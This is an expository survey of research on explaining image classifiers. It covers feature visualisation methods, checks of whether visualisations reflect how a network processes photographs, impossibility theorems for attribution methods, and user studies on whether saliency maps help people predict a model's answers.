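This method, combined with ten or more kinds of random transformation, gave recognisable pictures for older networks such as VGG. Fel and colleagues found that it fails on newer networks no matter how many transformations they add. When they visualised all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer, the images contained far more high-frequency content on average than ImageNet photographs.

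Their own method, MACO, fixes this by force. Each wave has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which sets where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phase because people rely on it more than on magnitude when they recognise objects. MACO needs only two transformations, random crops and added noise, and has no penalty strength to set.

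MACO's drawback is that it cannot show evidence with an unusual mix of frequencies. Suppose someone has planted a fine, regular stripe in every training photograph of wolves and the network relies on it. A picture of that stripe needs unusually strong waves at a few frequencies, which MACO does not allow. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network has learned, including spurious features, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum, and that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation.

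The images that look most like a class are not the ones that activate its unit most strongly. On a vision transformer called FlexiViT, they removed the mask that hides unimportant areas, then the random crops, and then the noise. The images' average class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but their distance from photographs of the class also rose, from 572 to 707.

### Learned image generators

In 2016, Nguyen and others restricted the search further with a generator, a second network $G$ that turns a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They trained it to reproduce ImageNet photographs from codes that a classifier had computed for them. The ascent then adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

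$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big[a(G(h)) - R(h)\big]$$

This gives natural colours and whole objects. Earlier methods often scattered fragments of an object, such as a bell pepper, over the image. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether those networks had learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local features such as shiny green skin. They add that the fragments may also be a side effect of changing pixels one by one, since adding more patches of skin easily raises the score.

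A generator cannot settle this question, because it has learned to draw whole peppers and would probably draw one even if the classifier used only the skin. Likewise, if a classifier recognised wolves by their muzzles, the generator could add the legs, the tail and a snowy forest. Fel and colleagues concluded that the generator's contribution cannot be separated from the classifier's, and left methods that use a generator out of their comparison.

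### Classes with several appearances

Gradient ascent produces one image at a time, but a class unit can respond to very different things. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. Suppose a wolf unit scores 12 for a close-up of a muzzle and 11 for a distant animal in snow. An ascent that finds the highest score will show the muzzle, so the absence of snow from the image is no evidence that the network ignores snow.

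Running the ascent again from different noise often produces similar images, so researchers have tried several other ways of getting variety. One is to sort the training photographs of a class into groups and start from the average image of each group. Another is to reward differences between the images. A third is to activate two units together, so that "bird" with "candles" and "bird" with "apron" give different birds.

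Nguyen and colleagues report only limited success with these methods. The user must choose the number of groups or how different the images should be, and no setting guarantees that every appearance will be shown. Starting from groups of photographs also brings back the problem of the bird on the branch, because the starting image already contains whatever the photographs in a group share.

### Comparing the processing of visualisations and photographs

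The strength of the activations is another reason to doubt that a visualisation explains how a network handles photographs. According to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), synthetic images almost always activate their target units about ten times as strongly as photographs do. Stopping the ascent early lowers the activation to the level that photographs produce, but the images look no more natural and hardly resemble anything meaningful.

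In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check whether feature visualisations reflect how a network processes photographs. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats in photographs, it should produce a high "cat" score by activating roughly the same units as photographs of cats do.

They tested the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* on Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each. For each layer, they then measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

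- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- a photograph and a visualisation of the same class.

The measure was the rank correlation between the two images' activations. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

Raw correlations are hard to compare across layers, because even unrelated photographs activate some of the same units. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put each layer on a common scale:

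$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{same}}$, $s_{\text{diff}}$ and $s_{\text{vis}}$ are the average correlations for the three kinds of pair, in the order above. A value of 1 means a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A value of 0 means it resembles them only as much as photographs of other classes do. For example, if photographs of the same class correlate at 0.40, photographs of different classes at 0.30 and visualisations with photographs of their class at 0.31, the normalised similarity is 0.1.

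The similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network's layers. In these layers, a visualisation of a cat produced activations no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation gave the same overall result.

The rise near the end is weaker evidence for visualisations than it may seem. The ascent raises the class score directly, so the last layers must reach a state that produces that score. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that two inputs can cause similar activations in a late layer even when earlier layers process them differently.

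### Objections to the check

Early layers respond to edges and colours, which could be quite different in a good drawing of a wolf and a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualisations may differ from photographs in such low-level features, but reply that the mismatch continues into layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts. They argue that if a visualisation shows what makes something a cat, its similarity to photographs of cats should already be high in those layers. This reply seems right for the middle layers, but low similarity in the first few layers is only a minor fault.

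Another possible explanation is that visualisations are unusual inputs. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with new photographs of the ImageNet classes (ImageNet-V2) and with photographs of objects outside those classes (NINCO). In all but the last few layers, even two NINCO photographs of the same class produced more similar activations than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph of its class did. An ordinary change in the type of photograph therefore does not explain the result. Visualisations may still be much stranger inputs than NINCO photographs, but they would then still be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs.

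The layout of the images may explain part of the mismatch. The comparison treats each position in a layer as a separate unit, and the largest layer has 802,816 units. Photographs tend to have one main subject near the middle, while visualisations often repeat a pattern across the image. Two images could therefore activate the same filters in different places and have a low correlation. Averaging each filter's responses over the image before comparing them would show how much this matters.

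The normalisation also magnifies noise in layers where photographs of the same class are barely more alike than unrelated ones. If the gap between the two baselines is 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the visualisations' correlation moves the result by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers with a gap below 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers. Although a low value in one layer is weak evidence, a run of low values over two thirds of the network is hard to explain by noise.

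The check covered ten classes, one network and one visualisation method, and Geirhos and colleagues say other networks might give different results. A misleading image can also pass the check. For example, every cow in the training photographs might stand on grass, and a unit might respond only to the grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would then activate the same units as the photographs do, but a reader would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

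### Using visualisations to explore

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. If a visualisation of "wolf" contains white, grainy areas, that is a reason to suspect that the network uses snow to recognise wolves. Confirming this would require a separate test, such as recording how the network classifies photographs of wolves on grass and huskies in snow.

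They also advise always showing visualisations alongside photographs from the dataset, which help people predict a unit's responses more than synthetic images do. A photograph is a normal input, but it contains many things that may not matter to the unit. A visualisation leaves out some of these, but the network may process it abnormally. A pattern that appears in both is a better candidate for testing than one that appears in only one of them.

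Visualisations are less suitable for an outside audit, because someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualisations while barely changing how it classifies photographs. The same paper proves limits on what anyone can predict about a network from the image that activates it most.

### Newer methods and the processing check

Geirhos and colleagues asked developers of new visualisation methods to run their check, and *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a similar one. Its method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates what a unit responds to in it. The paper reports that the network processes the resulting images along a natural circuit. Starting from a photograph makes this easier, because the finished image still resembles it. The result therefore supports using such images to explain a unit's response to one photograph more than it supports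 visualisations made from noise.

Two more recent papers neither cite the check nor include it in their main experiments. The first, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximising the unit. To visualise a class, it takes 50 photographs of that class, records their activations in several layers, and adjusts a synthetic image until the activations in each channel have a similar distribution. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 9 and 4 for the synthetic image, and the photographs' sorted values average 1, 3 and 5. VITAL pairs the values by rank, so the targets are 1, 5 and 3, and it reduces the squared differences between the values and their targets. This discourages repeating a pattern all over the image, which would produce too many high values.

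Görgün and colleagues measured how often the visualised network assigned each image to the intended class, and how often a separate model, CLIP, did so:

| Network and judge | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, judged by itself | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% | not given |
| ResNet-50, judged by CLIP | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16, judged by itself | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% | not given |
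| ViT-L-16, judged by CLIP | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |

The figures for the two older methods can be low even though both maximise the class score, because another class's score can rise even higher. ResNet-50 classified one MACO image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. Fel and colleagues had reported much better results for MACO, with six other networks correctly classifying between 82% and 97% of the images made for a different ResNet. The two studies used different networks and settings, so MACO's quality seems to depend heavily on both.

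VITAL's images are much easier to recognise, and 58 people in a user study rated them above the alternatives. But CLIP recognised the images VITAL made for one transformer more often than it recognised real photographs, which suggests that they are plausible pictures of the classes but not necessarily good evidence about the transformer.

A stronger reason for caution is that VITAL's standard objective for visualising a class does not include the class score. The class affects the images only through the choice of photographs. If we replaced the weights of ResNet-50's final layer with random ones, the network would classify at random, but VITAL would produce the same images because it uses only the earlier layers. Its images can show which features of the photographs those layers encode, but not which ones the class score depends on. If all the wolf photographs contain snow, snow will tend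 to appear in the image whether or not the network uses it to recognise wolves.

Görgün and colleagues also tried weighting the activations by their relevance to the class, using LRP or guided backpropagation. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, this removed the stem and left only the cap and the colour of its spores. They describe this as a trade-off between how well people understand the images and how faithful the images are to the network's reasoning. The weighted version at least depends on the class score, but it also has the faults that randomisation tests exposed in LRP and guided backpropagation.

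VITAL would probably do well on the processing check because it is designed to make a visualisation's activations similar to those of photographs. Passing the check would therefore be weak evidence that the visualisation shows what the class unit responds to, as with the cow on grass.

The second paper, by Zhou and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. Their method, EnergyDPS, nudges each step towards a higher activation of the chosen feature. In place of one extreme image, it aims to draw varied samples from the distribution

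$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p$ is the diffusion model's distribution of images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the nudge. Drawing several samples could help with units that respond to several appearances. It also avoids a weakness of two other recent methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, which steer a diffusion model through text prompts and so favour patterns that words can describe.

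Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, rather than on class units. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, at similar levels of activation. Zhou and colleagues call images faithful if they activate the feature strongly, which is a weaker requirement than showing how the model processes photographs.

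EnergyDPS also brings back the problem of the 2016 generator, because the diffusion model can add whatever usually accompanies a pattern in photographs. Zhou and colleagues accept that a model of natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses.

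## What can be proved about predicting a model from its explanations

Experiments on particular networks don't show whether a better method or a more careful reader could predict those networks better. Two groups of theorems partly answer this, one about attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and the other about images that maximise a unit's activation. Both show that very different models can have the same explanation, so nobody can be sure of predicting a model from its explanation alone.

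The proofs share an argument. Anyone who sees only the explanation must make the same prediction for every model with that explanation. If two of those models behave differently on a new input, the prediction is wrong for at least one of them.

### Complete and linear attributions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove their main result for any attribution method that is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. SHAP usually averages the output over many baseline inputs $x'$, drawn from a distribution $\mu$, instead of using a single baseline.

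Linearity means that the credits for a sum of models are the sums of their credits. The theorem depends on what happens when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. For an input $x$, Integrated Gradients and SHAP then both give feature $j$ the credit

$$\phi_j(f,x) = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mu}[g_j(x'_j)]$$

This credit compares the feature's actual value with its baseline values. It doesn't depend on how $g_j$ behaves just above or below the actual value, though users often want to know about that behaviour.

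Suppose a "wolf" score depends only on the amount of snow $s$, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Here are two possible models:

$$f_A(s) = s, \qquad f_B(s) = 3s - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.5)$$

Both models give 0 for the baseline and 1 for the photograph, so both methods give the snow a credit of 1 in either model. If the snow increases to 1.1, the first model's score rises to 1.1 and the second's falls to 0.9. A user can't predict from the credit whether the score will rise or fall.

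### The prediction task as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues state the task as a choice between two hypotheses about the model near $x$. In the snow example, $H_0$ is that a little more snow raises the score, and $H_1$ is that it lowers the score. A user sees the attributions $\phi$ and chooses $H_1$ with probability $h(\phi)$. The rule $h$ can be anything, including a complicated program.

Two numbers measure how well the rule works. Specificity is the chance of choosing $H_0$ when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of choosing $H_1$ when it is true. Each is the lowest value over all the models that fit the hypothesis:

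$$\text{Spec} = \min_{f \in H_0}\big[1 - h(\phi(f,x))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \min_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(f,x))$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and chooses $H_1$ 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Random guessing always gives a total of 1. The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee more:

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

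The proof starts with one model that fits $H_0$ and another that fits $H_1$. Both can be changed near the baseline, which is far from $x$, so that they have the same attributions $a$. Their behaviour near $x$ stays the same, so each still fits its own hypothesis. The rule then chooses $H_1$ with probability $h(a)$ for both models. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - h(a)$ and its sensitivity at most $h(a)$, so their sum is at most 1.

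The proof works only if the class of possible models is mildly rich, which roughly means that a model's behaviour near an input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Linear models fail this condition because their slope is the same everywhere, so the sign of a credit, together with the baseline, shows which way the score will move. Neural networks meet it easily, and the second snow model needed only one ReLU. Similar results apply to deciding whether a model uses a spurious feature and to advising people how to change an input to get a different decision.

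The plain gradient isn't complete, but it does better on the snow question. At $s = 1$ it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second, because it depends only on the model's behaviour right at the photograph. Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution methods fail when they are used to answer questions they were not designed for, which fits this case. A credit of 1 correctly accounts for the difference from the baseline in both models, but the user asked about something else.

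### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model to solve it. For example, adding snow to a photograph and rerunning the classifier shows whether more snow raises the score. For the photograph with two banks of snow, four runs (both banks visible, each one alone, neither) are enough to show that the classifier needs one bank but not both.

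When many features can change together, the number of model runs that Bilodeau and colleagues need for a guaranteed answer grows exponentially with the number of features, and is already about 20,000 for 10 features. No one could do enough runs for the 150,528 numbers in an ordinary colour image. The approach is practical for images only if the user asks about a few regions or a few specific changes, and the answer then covers only those.

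### What a user would need to know about the model

The gradient handles very small changes, but it can mislead about larger ones. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine when a gradient, or another explanation of a single prediction, reveals anything about other inputs. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the user considers possible, and define two smaller sets:

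$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

The first set contains every model that gives the observed output for input $x_0$, and the second contains those that also have the observed explanation $\mathcal{E}$. The requirement for the explanation to be informative is very weak: it must have a nonzero probability of ruling out at least one combination of outputs that models in the first set can give on a random sample of other inputs.

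Gradients don't help a user predict the model when it could be any differentiable function, even if the user knows a limit on how steep the function can be. We can bend such a function in a tiny region around $x_0$ to give it any permitted gradient there, without changing its outputs on the sample. Gradients become informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the gradient changes. For example, suppose the slope of the score with respect to snow is 2 at the photograph and can change by at most 1 per unit of snow. If the snow increases by 0.5, the score must rise by between 0.875 and 1.125.

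SHAP has the same problem with decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. It is uninformative unless the user knows a limit on the trees' depth. Any finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations is still uninformative for the same unrestricted classes of model, so explaining several representative predictions gives no guarantee about the model as a whole.

Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data and leave images to future work. They point out that robust image classifiers tend to have more readable gradients, which would fit their theorem if the gradients of those classifiers change more slowly. Adversarial training also improved gradient maps in the DiffROAR tests. But users rarely know how fast the gradient of a deep classifier can change, and a limit that holds for every possible image may be too loose to help.

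### Predicting a unit from its maximum

For feature visualisation, Geirhos and colleagues prove a similar result under generous assumptions. They suppose that the optimisation works perfectly, and they also give the reader the image that activates the unit least. Let $f(x)$ be the activation for image $x$, with pixels and activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reader receives

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max})$$

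A decoder $D$, which can be any rule, uses the two extreme images and their activations to predict the activation for every other image.

One simple decoder always predicts the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. It is never wrong by more than half the range, but it tells the reader nothing about which images activate the unit. The first theorem is that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For any network unit $f$ and any decoder $D$, there is another possible unit $f'$ with the same two extremes for which

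$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \ \ge\ \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Two functions of one number show why. Let $x$ be the share of a picture that is covered by snow, and compare

$$f_1(x) = x^{20}, \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - (1 - x)^{20}$$

The units $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 0 without snow and 1 when the whole picture is snow, so they have the same visualisation. Both also rise whenever the amount of snow increases. Yet in a picture that is half snow, $f_1$ is about 0.000001 and $f_2$ is about 0.999999, so making the same prediction for both units gives an error of at least 0.499 for one of them. $f_1$ is still only 0.12 when snow covers 90% of the picture, while $f_2$ is already 0.88 when it covers 10%.

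Geirhos and colleagues use two piecewise linear functions in their proof. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme images, then climbs to its maximum. The other climbs to its maximum by the halfway point and stays there. The functions differ by the full range at the halfway point, and a neural network can represent both exactly.

The second theorem concerns the easier question of whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The table shows when a reader can be sure of answering each question correctly.

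| What the reader knows about the function | Can the reader predict its value, even approximately? | Can the reader tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its expected error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
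| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no decoder works for every function in the class. The result is weaker for convex functions, where the proof guarantees an error of at least a quarter of the range instead of half. A limit on the slope helps if it leaves the function little freedom. For example, if a function of one input rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and its slope can't exceed 1, it must be a straight line. But a limit of 2 is loose enough to allow both functions used in the proof.

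The result for linear functions is surprising because they are so simple, but the four-pixel classifier from the start of the report shows how it arises. Its weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and gradient ascent turned the first three pixels fully bright. A classifier with weights of 4.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0 and the same bias has the same highest- and lowest-scoring images, with the same scores of 1,252.7 and 3.2. But if only the first pixel is fully bright, the original classifier gives a score of 385.7 and the other gives 1,023.2. The midpoint between the highest and lowest scores is 628, so the original classifier's score is closer to the lowest and the other's is closer to the highest.

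Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make linear functions predictable. In the earlier example, a penalty on bright pixels changed the best image to 75, 65, 105 and 0, which is proportional to the weights. The same penalty would give 200, 25, 20 and 0 for the other classifier, so we could now tell the two classifiers apart by their images. A deep network has no single list of weights that could be recovered this way.

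Showing the reader several photographs that strongly activate the unit wouldn't solve the problem either, because two functions can have the same ten highest points and still behave very differently near those points.

### Rankings that must hold for every retrained model

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different kind of limit, on ranking features by their overall importance. The result concerns models trained repeatedly on the same kind of data, where some features are strongly correlated. For example, if snow and pine trees usually appear together in photographs of wolves, one training run may produce a network that relies more on snow, and another may produce one that relies more on pines.

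Caraker and colleagues want a ranking to be faithful to each model, stable across training runs and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order, not that credits add up. A stable ranking that puts snow first is unfaithful to the second network, and one that puts pines first is unfaithful to the first, so no ranking can have all three properties. The proof takes only four lines because it assumes that training can produce both networks. It doesn't show how often this happens, but in a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances over many trained models and reporting ties between features that the models use interchangeably.

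This theorem would still hold if a saliency method described each of the two networks perfectly, so it isn't about predicting a single model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods with both completeness and linearity can't guarantee correct predictions about a model's behaviour. Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise this earlier result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, though Integrated Gradients has both.

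### Worst cases and ordinary networks

None of these theorems shows that predictions from explanations always fail. The results on predicting a single model show that each rule for reading an explanation fails for some possible model, but the rule may still work well for the model a user has. For example, a reader who assumes that a unit's activation rises evenly with the amount of snow will be right if the unit behaves that way. People can predict some units better than chance from visualisations, which Geirhos and colleagues consider consistent with the theorems because a reader's assumptions can happen to suit a particular unit.

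Geirhos and colleagues built real networks that behave like the counterexamples. They gave a ResNet-50 extra filters that are inactive on photographs and respond only to the much stronger activations that visualisations cause. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, although they still responded to photographs as before and the network's accuracy did not change.

They also built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has the visualisation of a doughnut. Let $F$ be the activation of the feather unit and $D$ that of the doughnut unit. A small added classifier gives $E = 1$ for photographs and $E = 0$ for synthetic images. With a large constant $k$, the new unit computes

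$$A = \max(0,\ D - kE) + \max(0,\ F + kE - k)$$

If $D = 2$, $F = 7$ and $k = 100$, the new unit's activation is 7 for a photograph and 2 for a synthetic image. Gradient ascent on the new unit therefore increases the doughnut unit's activation. Using this circuit to swap the visualisations of the whole last layer of Inception-V1 reduced its accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

These networks were deliberately tampered with, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces misleading explanations. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly find, but they leave open how likely this is. Answering that would require knowing which functions networks tend to learn from real data.

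Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks and found that predictions based on attributions were often close to chance. For images, they tested only predictions about changes to single pixels. Most people use a saliency map to judge whether a whole region matters, and a map could be useful for that even if it doesn't help them predict the effect of changing one pixel. The paper also proves a result for the average case, but any such result depends on how likely each model is assumed to be.

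Some of the negative results use certainty as their standard, which is stricter than practice requires. Günther and colleagues consider rules of the form "inputs in this region get the same answer as this one". For trees of unlimited depth, a rule that holds for the whole region is informative, but one that holds for 95% of it is not, because any finite sample could consist entirely of exceptions. Yet someone who used the 95% rule to predict the answer for a random input from the region would be right 95% of the time. They leave high-probability arguments of this kind to future research, and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code.

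A developer who claims that an explanation makes a classifier predictable has to test that claim on that classifier, for example with the predicting-the-predictor test. Running the classifier on the test photographs already shows how it classifies them, so the explanations are useful only if they help people predict its behaviour on many other images it hasn't been run on.

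## Experiments in which people predict what the model will do

In an experiment with 1,150 people, Colin and colleagues tested whether six kinds of saliency map made the outputs of three classifiers easier to predict. Some maps helped with two of the classifiers, but none helped with the third. Other researchers have run similar experiments on feature visualisations, mostly for units inside a network rather than for class outputs.

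### How the test works

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images. Six groups also saw a saliency map with every image they studied, and each group's maps came from a different method. A seventh group saw no maps. An eighth saw maps from a program that marks whatever stands out in a picture without using the classifier, to check whether maps help only by making people look more carefully. Nobody saw maps while predicting. Participants could look back at the studied images, so the test did not depend on memory.

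Colin and colleagues measure how useful a method is after $K$ studied images with the ratio

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied } K \text{ images with maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied } K \text{ images without maps}}$$

A utility above 1 means the maps helped. For one classifier, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of its answers correctly in the three rounds, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which combine into an overall utility of 1.34.

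The first classifier sorted huskies from wolves and relied on the background. It was wrong on half of the images shown, so a participant who just named the animal would predict its answer correctly only half the time. The second classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third was a standard ResNet-50, tested on photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confuses. It was also wrong on half of the images shown. After screening, each classifier had about 240 participants, or 30 per group.

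| Maps seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Maps that ignore the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no maps.

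Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the husky classifier, probably because even a coarse map can show that a network uses the background. For the leaf classifier, where the evidence may be as fine as a leaf's veins, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did slightly better than Grad-CAM. Gradient times input did worst on leaves, although its maps are just as fine-grained. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit for both classifiers.

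The ratios are not comparable between classifiers. People without maps predicted 70% to 79% of the leaf classifier's answers correctly, so even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only about 1.33, which is below the 1.34 that Grad-CAM achieved for huskies.

For the foxes, people without maps were right about 60% of the time, and no method improved on this significantly. This is evidence against using maps to understand a network's errors, but it comes from one pair of classes and small groups. Colin and colleagues also conclude from the eighth group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, because that group did slightly worse than people without maps on two classifiers and slightly better on the third.

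### Whether more faithful maps are more useful

Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its score on the deletion test, which removes the pixels a map ranks as most important. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. Deletion scores did not predict usefulness, and if anything the relation was negative, since some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in the husky and leaf tasks.

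One possible reason is that people don't benefit from more faithful maps. The deletion test may also be a poor measure of faithfulness, since its results depend on which pixels replace the deleted ones. The six methods also differ in how noisy and spread out their maps look, which could hide any effect of faithfulness.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided these problems by controlling how correct the explanations were. Participants saw curves instead of photographs, so they could not fall back on recognising an object. Each curve wandered at random over 200 points and contained one added peak or valley, 30 points wide. A simulated classifier answered "A" for an added peak and "B" for an added valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size made the added one hard to spot without help. A heat map marked its position, and the researchers shifted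 the map by different amounts so that it covered all or only part of the added peak or valley.

The 200 participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. They could see the heat map throughout, but its position did not reveal the answer. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Share of the map on the right region | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
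| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The correctness of the map clearly affected how well people did. When the map covered 70% of the right region, people did little better than guessing, and nobody scored above 75%. It is unclear from the study whether a smaller error matters, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two rows runs from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better.

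This makes it more likely that the problem in the earlier experiment was the deletion scores rather than faithfulness itself. But small errors in saliency maps may do less harm with photographs than they did here, because people could often work out what a slightly misplaced highlight was meant to cover.

Even perfectly correct maps helped only some people. Some participants who saw them reached high accuracy while others stayed near 50%, and only 14 of 51 correctly described the pattern that separated the classes. The map showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that the classes differed in the direction of the bump.

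### Where the evidence is and what it is

Colin and colleagues give a similar explanation for their result on foxes. A map that highlights the background is enough to explain the husky classifier, because snow and grass look different. If the maps for both kinds of fox highlight the ears, a participant doesn't know whether the network uses their shape, size or colour, and so can't predict how it will classify a new photograph.

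To test this idea, Colin and colleagues measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a standard measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. Methods were less useful when the regions looked more alike, and for the foxes they looked very alike whatever the method. Colin and colleagues also considered whether some maps were too complex to learn from, and estimated complexity by how well each map compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful for the husky classifier, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, and complexity did not explain why every method failed on the foxes.

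The similarity result fits the explanation well, but it is a correlation across only three datasets, which also differed in the network used, how often it was wrong and how much people already knew about the subject. A better test would keep the classifier and photographs the same, show two groups where the evidence is, and tell only one group what it is. Fel, one of the researchers, pursued this idea in a thesis that covers methods for extracting and displaying the visual concepts a network uses. The thesis also considers another explanation, that people struggle to predict these networks because they don't reason as people do.

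### Judging whether an answer is right

Many users want to know whether a classifier's answer is right, which is a different task from predicting the answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested how well 320 people could judge a ResNet-34's answers. Each participant saw a photograph with the network's answer and confidence, and decided whether to accept the answer. Some also saw a saliency map. Others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the one being classified, as measured using the network's last convolutional layer.

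| Shown with the answer and its confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network confident. The map of the most noticeable object came from a separate program that doesn't use the classifier, but it was about as helpful as Grad-CAM. On ImageNet, the nearest photographs helped significantly more than either of these two maps.

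The percentages are easy to misread because the network had misclassified two thirds of the test images, and half of those had been deliberately altered. Someone who rejected every answer would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues also found that most explanations made people more likely to accept an answer. That tendency lowers accuracy when most answers are wrong, even if it would do no harm when most are right.

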